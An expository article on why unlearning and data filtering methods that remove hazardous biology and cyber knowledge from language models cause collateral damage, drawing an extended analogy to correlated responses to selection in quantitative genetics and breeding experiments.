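# How capability entanglement limits targeted removal of dangerous knowledge

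## What removing dangerous knowledge from a model involves

A large language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, including encyclopedias, computer code, forum posts and scientific papers. In the process it learns things its developer would rather leave out, such as virology that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, or techniques for breaking into computer systems. Developers usually train models to refuse questions on these subjects, but the knowledge remains in the model, and determined users keep finding ways around the refusals. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the knowledge or prevent the model from learning it.

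Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can cause *collateral damage*, a fall in performance on knowledge the developer meant to keep. Suppose a developer wants a model that can tutor a biology student and explain how a vaccine works, but can't help with hazardous virology. Virology involves the same cells, genes and proteins as the rest of biology, so removing it may also make the model worse at biology. The developer would want to know how much of that loss is unavoidable. The suspected cause of collateral damage is usually *entanglement*, the sharing of subject matter, text or network structure between the knowledge the developer wants to remove and the rest. Animal and plant breeders have long had a similar problem, because selecting on one trait changes other traits that depend on the same genes, and geneticists have equations that predict by how much.

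Choosing which knowledge to remove requires judgement. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) divide biological knowledge into general biology, expert-level virology and weapons information. They propose removing the expert-level virology while preserving as much general biology as possible, reasoning that nobody can get from general biology to a weapon without the virology.

### Weights, error and representations

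A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

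The *gradient* of the error is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the error fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats this with the next batch of text, an enormous number of times. Nothing in this procedure separates facts by subject, so a step that lowers the error on a virology paper may well change weights that the model also uses for a paragraph about yeast.

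A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers. This list is the model's *representation* of the token in its context. Later layers work only with the output of earlier ones, so garbling a representation partway through the stack also garbles the model's final output.

### Before, during or after training

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) groups the ways of restricting a model by whether they act on the training data, the learning process or the deployed system. Controls on the deployed system, such as filters that screen questions and answers, leave the knowledge in the model. The other controls target the knowledge itself, and developers can apply them at three points.

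*Data filtering* happens before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked every training document against a list of biological keywords and removed those it flagged. In one version, a small classifier restored some of the flagged documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Filtering is conceptually simple, but as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, it depends on finding nearly all of the relevant text, and a developer who discovers a gap afterwards has to train the model again.

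During training, a developer can try to confine the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as being about that subject can change only those weights, and the developer sets them to zero at the end of training.

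*Unlearning* changes a finished model's weights so that it loses the chosen knowledge. Most of the literature concerns this approach because it is much cheaper than training a new model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) want the altered model to behave as if it had never seen the text in question. For hazardous knowledge the target is vaguer, because the developer wants to remove a whole field but has only samples of it to work from. Removing an ability also differs from suppressing it, since a model can fail a test and still hold traces of the knowledge being tested. Siddiqui and colleagues note that many methods presented as removing abilities seem to suppress them instead.

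### Forget, retain and adjacent sets

Unlearning needs examples of what the model should lose, called the *forget set*, and examples of what it should keep, called the *retain set*. Li and colleagues built their biological forget set from research papers and their cybersecurity forget set from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub.

*Adjacent knowledge* is harmless knowledge close in subject to the forget set, and one would expect the damage to show there. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) divides English Wikipedia into three parts. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, form the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences are adjacent, and everything else, from history to geography, forms the retain set. The experiments use the adjacent articles only for measurement and never give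 them to the unlearning methods. This test is harsh but realistic, because no developer can list every harmless fact that borders on a dangerous one.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest unlearning method runs training backwards. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed it for private data: negate the training objective, so that each step raises the model's error on the forget set where ordinary training would lower it. Used alone, this tends to wreck the model, so researchers add a term that keeps the error on the retain set low. With $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, the method minimises

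$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{error to keep low}}\;-\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{error to drive up}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts against keeping.

Reversing training to make a model forget can wreck it because the updates don't fade as they do in ordinary training. Ordinarily, the update from an example shrinks as the model gets it right. In the simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues use to explain this, the update is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct answer, which shrinks towards zero as that probability rises. When training is reversed, the same factor grows towards one as the model forgets the example, and the updates never stop because the error has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues call the result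 catastrophic collapse, in which usefulness drops quickly to zero and the model produces gibberish. Some versions of the method reduce the problem. The one that Wybitul and colleagues test weights each token by the model's confidence in it, so that the updates act mostly on the best-learned predictions.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) builds a brake into the objective. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They treat everything in the forget set as a rejected answer and do without the preferred one. The loss is

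$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent, multiplied for each example by

$$W=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

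At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1, so the first step is plain gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, $W$ falls to about 0.67 once the model gives the forget text half its original probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth of the original probability, so examples the model has already forgotten have little effect on the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

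NPO limits how far the model drifts but does not identify which harmless knowledge the drift could damage, so in practice researchers also pair it with a retain term.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, ignores the model's output and works on representations. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the representation of token $t$ at one chosen layer and $h_0(t)$ for the same thing in the original model. RMU minimises

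$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\right\|^2$$

where each term averages over the tokens of its set. Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, $c$ sets how large the misdirected activity becomes, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. On hazardous text the first term drives the representation towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot use. On harmless text the second term holds the representation where it was. The procedure changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Whether this erases anything is open to doubt: Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite a finding that much of the effect comes from noise that floods the network when it meets a hazardous context.

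Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but instead used WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU worked better with WikiText because a retain set too similar to the forget set restored the knowledge the method was removing. As a result, the objective does not specifically protect ordinary biology. The practice continues in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which pairs the hazardous documents of Li and colleagues with WikiText.

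### Perplexity, WMDP and MMLU

*Perplexity* is the exponential of a model's average error per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Measuring it requires only text, not exam questions. It also works on models too small to pass an exam, which is why Rathi and Radford rely on the underlying error for their smaller models. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) divides a passage's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

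A model's perplexity on a passage can rise without the model losing the facts in it, because the model may only have become worse at predicting the wording. Su and colleagues checked this on one model after gradient ascent. On passages far from the forget set, perplexity rose to 2.3 times its original value, but accuracy on questions about those passages fell by only 2.9 percentage points. On the forget set, perplexity rose fivefold and accuracy fell by 9.3 points. Both measures showed more damage on the forget set, but perplexity made the damage look much larger than accuracy did, at least for this model and method.

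The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (*WMDP*) by Li and colleagues, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts instead wrote questions about the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge and about closely related topics. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a model that scores high may still be unable to carry out the dangerous work.

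The multiple-choice format also lets a model answer some questions correctly without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so it is risky to treat a middling score as evidence of leftover knowledge. They made one subset of 868 questions by dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and another of 1,076 questions on which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

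General knowledge is usually measured with *MMLU*, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, with at least 100 multiple-choice questions in each. Estimated expert accuracy is about 89.8%, and people without special training scored 34.5%. The test's breadth makes its average a poor gauge of collateral damage. If unlearning lowered scores by 30 points in two subjects and left the other 55 unchanged, an average that counted every subject equally would fall by about one point. Scores for individual subjects are more informative, and Li and colleagues report them for college biology, virology and their computing counterparts.

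Researchers have to decide what counts as damage from unlearning. Li and colleagues treat a lower score on MMLU's virology questions as a sign that unlearning went too far. O'Brien and colleagues leave those questions out of their measure of harmless biology because they overlap too much with what WMDP tests, so the same drop would not count as damage in their study.

### Three kinds of entanglement

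Researchers use the word "entangled" for several situations that call for different remedies.

Entanglement in the subject matter means that the same fact can be used for both good and harm. Research on viral vectors, which carry genes into cells, supports gene therapy and also appears in WMDP. A description of a software vulnerability helps both the engineer who patches it and the intruder who exploits it. Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. Barez and colleagues add that a harmful ability can arise from combining individually harmless pieces, in which case there may be no dangerous fact to remove. Better removal methods can't change what a fact can be used for, but a developer can still decide who gets it, for instance by giving approved researchers the unrestricted model.

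Entanglement in the text means that wanted and unwanted material appear in the same passage, even when the two have little to do with each other. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, acquired some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. French and English are separable subjects, but deleting every document that contained French would also have removed a good deal of English. Removing smaller pieces of text and labeling them better can, at least in principle, overcome this kind of entanglement.

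Entanglement in the network means the model uses the same representations, pathways or weights for both dangerous and harmless knowledge. It is a property of a particular trained model, so nobody can determine it from the facts or the documents alone. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same Wikipedia text and varied how much of the training used selective gradient masking, which produced different degrees of overlap between biology and everything else.

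Researchers hold three competing views about which of these causes the harm. The most pessimistic is that dangerous and useful knowledge are largely the same, so any method that removes one must also remove some of the other. The second is that the overlap results from how developers train models, and that different training should reduce it. The third is that the knowledge is separable enough in existing models, and that most of the damage comes from crude unlearning methods that disturb far more of the network than necessary.

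## How geneticists predict the side effects of selection

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin remarked that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, and that a breeder who kept selecting for one trait would almost certainly change other parts of the animal unintentionally. He attributed this to "the mysterious laws of correlation". Breeders can now estimate these side effects using quantitative genetics, the study of how traits that vary by degree are inherited. From measurements of related animals, they can estimate how much selecting for one trait will change another, and how much slower progress will be if the other trait has to stay the same.

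### Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium

*Pleiotropy* is the influence of one gene on several traits. In phenylketonuria, a mutation in a single gene disables an enzyme that processes the amino acid phenylalanine, which then builds up and affects the nervous system and the skin. Sometimes a gene affects a second trait only through the first. For example, a variant that raises LDL cholesterol also raises the risk of coronary disease. Either way, selecting for a variant also selects for all of its effects.

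Two traits can also be correlated because of *linkage disequilibrium*, a non-random association between variants of different genes. Suppose one gene affects only coat colour and another affects only leg length, but most animals with the dark variant also carry the long-legged one, perhaps because the herd descends from a recent cross between two breeds. Selecting for dark coats would lengthen legs too, at least at first, because whenever an animal makes eggs or sperm, *recombination* reshuffles the gene variants it got from its two parents and separates some of these pairs.

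In a large population that mates at random, the association shrinks each generation by a fraction equal to the chance that recombination separates the two genes. For genes on different chromosomes, that chance is one half, so only about a thousandth of the association remains after ten generations. If the genes are so close together that recombination separates them 1% of the time, the association takes about 69 generations to halve.

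Recombination can't separate the effects of a single pleiotropic gene. Schluter (1996) writes in *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance* that linkage disequilibrium between species that have stopped interbreeding breaks down extremely fast, while variants with pleiotropic effects could linger for some time. A breeder predicting only the next generation can ignore the difference between linkage disequilibrium and pleiotropy, but it matters a great deal over many generations.

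### Genetic and phenotypic correlation

Breeders measure animals, and the measurements mix inheritance with circumstances. The *phenotypic correlation* is simply the correlation between two traits as they appear in the animals. The *genetic correlation* is the correlation between the heritable parts of the two traits in a population. Each animal has a *breeding value* for each trait, which is the sum of the average effects of the gene variants it carries. The genetic correlation between traits $X$ and $Y$ is

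$$r_G=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_A(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_A(X)\,\operatorname{Var}_A(Y)}}$$

where the subscript $A$ means that the variances and the covariance are those of breeding values. If height has a genetic variance of 36, weight has one of 117 and their genetic covariance is 36, the genetic correlation is about 0.55.

Genetic and phenotypic correlations can differ, even in sign. Suppose that the gene variants that raise milk yield tend to make cows leaner, but that well-fed cows both give more milk and put on more fat. The phenotypic correlation $r_P$ combines the two influences:

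$$r_P=h_Xh_Y\,r_G+e_Xe_Y\,r_E$$

Here $h_X^2$ and $h_Y^2$ are the *heritabilities*, the shares of each trait's variance that come from differences in breeding values. The remaining shares are $e_X^2$ and $e_Y^2$, and $r_E$ is the correlation between the non-heritable parts. With heritabilities of 0.25, a genetic correlation of −0.4 and an environmental correlation of +0.4, the phenotypic correlation is +0.2. A breeder who relied on the phenotypic correlation would expect selection for milk to produce fatter cows, but it would produce leaner ones. Genetic correlations usually resemble phenotypic ones, though, which helps because estimating genetic correlations takes records on many relatives and the estimates still tend to be imprecise.

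Two traits can have a genetic correlation of zero even when they depend on the same genes. If one gene raises both $X$ and $Y$, and another raises $X$ but lowers $Y$, their contributions to the covariance can cancel. When they do, selection on $X$ would leave the average of $Y$ roughly unchanged, even though both genes are pleiotropic.

### The breeder's equation and correlated responses

For a single trait, the standard prediction is the *breeder's equation*, which Blows and Hoffmann (2005), in *A Reassessment of Genetic Limits to Evolutionary Change*, write as

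$$R=h^2S$$

The *selection differential* $S$ is the average trait value of the animals that become parents minus the average of the whole population. The *response* $R$ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next, and $h^2$ is the heritability. If a flock averages 2.0 kg, its chosen parents average 2.5 kg and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation should average 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2 kg. Blows and Hoffmann point out that heritability is a ratio, so it can differ between two populations just because one lives in a more variable environment.

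Selection on $X$ also changes $Y$ if their breeding values covary. This *correlated response* is

$$CR_Y=i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_G\,\sigma_Y$$

where $i$ is the selection differential on $X$ divided by the phenotypic standard deviation of $X$, and $\sigma_Y$ is the phenotypic standard deviation of $Y$. Dividing by the response in $X$ itself gives a simpler expression:

$$\frac{CR_Y}{R_X}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_A(X,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}_A(X)}$$

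With the figures above, selection that raises average height by one unit also raises average weight by 36/36, or one unit. Selection that raises average weight by one unit raises average height by only 36/117, or about 0.31 units. The genetic correlation is 0.55 in both cases, so the correlation alone isn't enough to predict the size of a side effect.

### Lande's equation

Breeders and natural selection both tend to act on several traits at once. In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to cover this:

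$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf{z}}=\mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

On the left, $\Delta\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The *G-matrix*, $\mathbf{G}$, contains the traits' heritable variances on its diagonal and their heritable covariances elsewhere. It has three distinct entries for two traits and 210 for twenty. The *selection gradient*, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, has one entry per trait, which measures how steeply relative fitness (an individual's reproductive success divided by the population's average) rises with that trait when the other traits stay the same.

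Because each entry holds the other traits fixed, the gradient separates direct selection on a trait from apparent selection. Parents that a breeder picks for weight will probably also be tall, so height will have a selection differential even if the breeder ignored it. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the gradient as $\boldsymbol{\beta}=\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{S}$, where $\mathbf{P}$ is the table of phenotypic variances and covariances and $\mathbf{S}$ lists the selection differentials. For a single trait, $\beta$ is $S$ divided by the phenotypic variance, and Lande's equation reduces to $R=h^2S$.

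Written out for two traits, the equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar{X}=G_{XX}\beta_X+G_{XY}\beta_Y,\qquad \Delta\bar{Y}=G_{XY}\beta_X+G_{YY}\beta_Y$$

In each line, one term is the response to selection on the trait itself, and the other is the correlated response to selection on the other trait.

### Changing one trait while another stays still

Suppose both traits have a genetic variance of 1 and their genetic covariance is 0.8, which makes the genetic correlation 0.8 as well. A breeder wants less of $X$ and applies a gradient of −0.5 to $X$ alone:

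$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

$X$ falls by 0.5 as intended, but $Y$ falls by 0.4. To keep $Y$ where it is, the breeder has to select for it at the same time, with a gradient of +0.4:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.18\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now $Y$ doesn't change, but $X$ falls by only 0.18. The covariance works in both directions, so the selection that protects $Y$ pushes $X$ back up by 0.32. This smaller drop in $X$ is 36% of the unrestricted response, or $1-0.8^2$. A compromise gradient of +0.2 on $Y$ halves the side effect to 0.2 and lets $X$ fall by 0.34.

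With equal variances and a correlation of $r$, the share of the response that remains under full protection is $1-r^2$. The loss is small for weak correlations and becomes severe as the correlation approaches 1. The last column of the table assumes that the G-matrix and the strength of selection on $X$ stay constant.

| Genetic correlation | Response left in $X$ when $Y$ stays still | Generations needed to match ten of unrestricted selection |
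|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 13 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 28 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 53 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 503 |
| 1 | 0% | never |

At a correlation of 1, a gradient of −0.5 on $X$ needs a gradient of +0.5 on $Y$ to balance it, and then neither trait changes. Selection can still raise or lower both traits together, but it cannot lower $X$ without changing $Y$.

Breeders often score each animal on a *selection index*, a weighted sum of its measurements, and breed from the highest scorers. In 1959 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne and the poultry geneticist Arne Nordskog worked out how to choose the weights so that one trait changes while another doesn't. Their *restricted selection index* requires zero covariance between an animal's score and its breeding value for the restricted trait. High scorers then have, on average, the same breeding values for that trait as the rest of the herd, so breeding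 from them doesn't change the trait's average.

In the example, the weights $b_X$ and $b_Y$ must satisfy $0.8\,b_X+b_Y=0$. A breeder who wants less of $X$ would therefore score each animal as $-X+0.8Y$. This score has the same proportions as the gradient above and favours animals whose $X$ is low for their level of $Y$. With more than two traits, many sets of weights can meet the restriction, and the method uses the set with the greatest expected gain in the traits the breeder values.

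Later indices let the breeder fix the proportions in which several traits should change. In *Comparaison d'indices de sélection pour des gains respectant des proportions fixées*, Itoh and Yamada compare three of these, including a modification of the 1959 index, and prove them equivalent. For Brown Tsaiya laying ducks, a restricted index was predicted to add about two eggs per duck per generation while raising egg weight and body weight by less than 0.1%.

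### Conditional evolvability and autonomy

To extend the calculation to any number of traits, Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, distinguish two quantities. *Evolvability* is the response in the direction of selection, per unit of selection strength, when nothing restrains the other traits. For a single trait it equals the genetic variance. *Conditional evolvability* is how far a trait can respond to selection while other traits stay constant. Write $G_X$ for the genetic variance of $X$, $\mathbf{g}$ for the column of its genetic covariances with the traits that must not change, and $\mathbf{G}_R$ for the G-matrix of those traits. Then

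$$c_X=G_X-\mathbf{g}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{G}_R^{-1}\mathbf{g}$$

The second term is the part of the genetic variance in $X$ that the restricted traits account for. Subtracting it leaves the genetic variance in $X$ among animals that have the same breeding values for all the restricted traits. Selection can use only this remaining variance to change $X$ without changing those traits.

*Autonomy* is the conditional evolvability as a fraction of the ordinary evolvability:

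$$a_X=\frac{c_X}{G_X}=1-\rho^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the multiple correlation between $X$ and all the restricted traits. Hansen and Houle call $\rho^2$ the *integration* of $X$. In the two-trait example $\rho$ is 0.8, so the autonomy is 0.36.

In the wild, stabilizing selection can balance the gradients as a breeder would, because individuals that stray too far from the best value of a trait leave fewer offspring. Bolstad, Hansen and colleagues (2014) note in *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* that conditional evolvability depends on whether stabilizing selection exists, not on how strong it is. Under weak stabilizing selection, the other traits move further before the pull on them is balanced, but $X$ then responds at the same restricted rate as under strong selection.

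Hansen and Houle applied these measures to the wings of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They described wing shape by the positions of 12 vein intersections, which give 20 independent dimensions. They then asked how readily selection could turn the wing into that of each of seven related species without changing its shape in any other way. Autonomy in these directions ranged from 0.08 to 0.44, so preventing other changes in shape would remove 56% to 92% of the response to selection. But the population had genetic variation in all 20 dimensions, so selection could in principle still produce any of the seven shapes.

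Some populations have no genetic variation in certain combinations of traits, and the inverse in the formula may then not exist. *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) redefines the measures to cover this case. Conditional evolvability is zero whenever the selection gradient points even partly outside the directions in which the population varies. The simplest example is two traits with a correlation of 1. The population varies only in both together, so conditional evolvability is zero under selection on $X$ alone.

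Autonomy also depends on which traits a researcher includes. Adding another restricted trait can lower autonomy but never raise it, so an estimate based on a handful of traits may overstate autonomy in the whole organism.

### How weak correlations add up

Many weak correlations can bind a trait as tightly as one strong one. Suppose $X$ has a genetic correlation of 0.3 with each of ten other traits, that those ten are uncorrelated with one another, and that all variances are 1. Holding just one of the ten constant leaves 91% of the response in $X$. Because the ten don't overlap, each accounts for a separate 9% of the genetic variance in $X$, and holding all of them constant leaves

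$$1-10\times0.3^2=0.10$$

or 10% of the response. A single trait would need a correlation of about 0.95 with $X$ to restrict it that much. An eleventh trait of the same kind would bring the figure down to 1%, and a twelfth is mathematically impossible, because together the twelve would account for more than all of the variance in $X$.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the ten traits are uncorrelated with each other. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the traits would largely account for the same part of $X$, and holding all ten constant would leave about 84% of the response. The calculation therefore requires the whole G-matrix, not just the number of traits that correlate with $X$ or the strongest correlation.

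Walling, Morrissey and colleagues observe in *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* (2014) that most studies of wild populations have looked at traits two at a time, searching for correlations near −1 or +1, even though a mixture of intermediate correlations can also leave little or no genetic variation in the direction of selection. Blows and Hoffmann propose defining genetic constraint by the amount of that variation, rather than by the correlation between any two traits.

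Still, correlations between traits may have little effect on the response to selection. Walling and colleagues studied red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, using records of survival to breeding age, age at first breeding, yearly breeding success and lifespan in both sexes. They compared the response predicted from the estimated G-matrix with the response predicted when all the covariances were set to zero, and found only limited support for the idea that the covariances constrained the deer's response to selection. Their estimates come from a wild population with an incomplete pedigree, so they may have missed some of the constraint.

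### The line of least resistance

The *line of least resistance* is the direction in trait space in which a population has the most genetic variation. Schluter labels it $\mathbf{g}_{\max}$ and calculates it as the first principal component of the G-matrix. In the two-trait example, it is the direction in which $X$ and $Y$ rise or fall together by equal amounts. The genetic variance along it is 1.8, compared with 0.2 in the direction where one trait rises as the other falls. The response to selection tends to bend towards this line. When the breeder selected only on $X$, the response was 39 degrees from the intended direction and 6 degrees from the line of least resistance.

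Schluter tested whether the same thing happens in evolution. He estimated the G-matrix for five traits of threespine sticklebacks from a lake on Vancouver Island, using wild parents and laboratory-raised offspring from 67 families. The line of least resistance accounted for 71% of the total genetic variance. It lay 18 degrees from the main direction in which stickleback populations differ, compared with an average of about 68 degrees between two random directions. When he added published data on Galápagos finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice, the average angle was 35 degrees. Species that had diverged at a wide angle to the line had changed less.

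These comparisons were made after the species had evolved, so they can't establish that genetics influenced the direction of evolution. Schluter acknowledges that natural selection may have shaped both the genetic variation within populations and the differences between species. He also considers whether interbreeding between species increased genetic variation in the direction of their differences, but thinks this is less likely.

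Later work supports the pattern, though not always the focus on a single line of least resistance. Hansen and Houle's fly species had diverged in directions that were genetically easy but not the easiest. Evolvability in those directions was at least 2.4 times the average over all directions, even though their typical angle from the line of least resistance was 65 degrees, which on its own would suggest little connection. *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* (Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 81% of the plant populations examined had diverged from a reference population in directions of above-average evolvability.

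It is harder to explain why genetic variation should constrain evolution for so long. Bolstad and colleagues calculate that with a typical evolvability of 0.1% and typical strength of selection, a trait would double in about 770 generations, which is very short on an evolutionary scale. Yet in the tropical vine they studied, evolvability predicted how far populations had diverged. They suggest that the best values for the traits keep shifting, that selection towards them is weak, and that selection can use less variation than was measured.

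Lande's equation predicts only one generation ahead. The G-matrix gradually becomes less accurate as selection makes some gene variants more common and eliminates others, recombination breaks up linkage disequilibrium, and mutation adds new variation. Hansen and Houle's results suggest that its broad features lasted more than 50 million years in their group of flies, but a breeder who needs exact figures has to keep re-estimating it. Selection experiments test the equations more directly than comparisons among wild species do, because the experimenter knows which traits were under selection and how strongly.

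## What happened when breeders selected against a genetic correlation

According to Lande's equation, a genetic correlation below 1 slows the separation of two traits but never stops it. Experimenters can test this by breeding only from individuals whose traits run against the correlation, such as those with a large $X$ and a small $Y$. Suppose the traits have equal genetic variances and a genetic correlation of $r$, and selection pushes them in opposite directions with equal strength. Each trait then changes at $1-r$ times the rate it would have without the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, that is 20%, compared with 36% for the first trait when the second only has to stay constant.

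Most experiments of this kind have separated the traits. Conner, Karoly and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation*, list ten earlier experiments, eight of which succeeded. But only one of those eight had a rigorous published estimate showing a strong genetic correlation, so the traits in some of the others may have been easy to separate.

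### Radish flowers and mouse legs

Conner and colleagues studied a genetic correlation in wild radish that seemed hard to break. The flower's pollen-bearing anthers sit on stalks called filaments, which rise through a tube formed by the petals. Plants with longer filaments tend to have longer tubes, and the genetic correlation between the two lengths is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.06. The correlation had persisted through nine generations of random mating in two large populations. If it came from linkage disequilibrium between loosely linked genes, recombination would have weakened it in that time, so the likely cause is pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage.

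The researchers selected on the difference between filament length and tube length. They started six lines from 477 plants, breeding two for protruding anthers, two for sunken anthers and two at random. Each generation they grew 12 families per line and bred from the most extreme plant in each family. The first pair of selected lines differed by 3.4 standard deviations after eight generations, and the second pair differed by 5.8 after nine. In the second pair, the protruding line's filaments were 1.1 mm longer than the sunken line's, and its tubes were 2.0 mm shorter. Both parts are about 10 mm long. At that rate of change, wild radish would match the most extreme species in its family within 36 to 81 generations.

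The correlation still slowed the plants down considerably. In the natural population, the genetic variance was 0.65 for filament length and 0.56 for tube length, with a covariance of 0.49. The genetic variance of the difference was therefore

$$0.65+0.56-2\times0.49=0.23$$

Without the covariance it would have been 1.21, about five times as much. Conner and colleagues also get a factor of five using the selection they actually applied. The flowers changed somewhat less than Lande's equation predicted, but within its margin of error.

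After this selection, the genetic correlation was still between 0.81 and 0.91 in every line, with no consistent difference between selected and unselected plants. Selection had moved the averages apart, but within each line, plants with longer filaments still tended to have longer tubes. The averages of two traits can therefore diverge without the correlation between the traits weakening.

Selection has also changed one trait while holding a correlated trait constant. In *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014) bred two lines of mice for a longer tibia, or shin bone, without a heavier body. The genetic correlation between the two traits was 0.40 in one line and 0.48 in the other. After 14 generations, the selected mice had tibias 9% to 13% longer than unselected mice, and their body mass was not significantly different.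 This required selecting against body mass as well as for tibia length, as a restricted selection index would.

Lande's equation predicted that the mice's tibias would lengthen by 15.0% in one line and 13.1% in the other over the generations with full records, but they lengthened by only about 10% in both. Marchini and colleagues suspect that much of the shortfall arose in a few generations in which both traits shrank, probably because of conditions in the mouse colony.

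### Eyespot size and eyespot colour

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has wing eyespots, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold outer ring. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compares two selection experiments on these eyespots. One selected on the sizes of two forewing eyespots, which had a genetic correlation of 0.58. The other selected on the colour of two hindwing eyespots, meaning how much of each was black, and these colours had a genetic correlation of 0.68. With equal variances, these correlations would leave 42% and 32% of the response expected without a correlation, so a breeder would have expected both pairs to separate, with colour a little slower.

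Each experiment ran for ten generations, with two lines for each direction of selection. Selection easily separated the sizes of the two eyespots. Some lines ended up with a large front eyespot and a small rear one, and others with the reverse. Neither combination had existed in the starting population. For a given amount of selection, the two sizes changed about as fast in opposite directions as they did in the same direction in lines selected for two large or two small eyespots.

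Selection hardly separated the colours of the two eyespots. Colour shifted by two to three standard deviations when the experimenters selected for two blacker or two golder eyespots, but no new combination appeared when they selected for one of each. The response per unit of selection for one of each was 0.002 to 0.038, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in some lines, compared with 0.095 to 0.191 when they selected both eyespots in the same direction.

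Allen and colleagues think the difference lies in how the eyespots develop. A group of cells at the centre of each future eyespot releases a chemical signal whose strength largely determines the eyespot's size. The surrounding cells turn black or gold depending on how much of the signal reaches them. Each eyespot has its own source of signal, so a gene variant can enlarge one without changing the other. But the threshold for turning black seems to be the same across the wing, so changing it recolours every eyespot.

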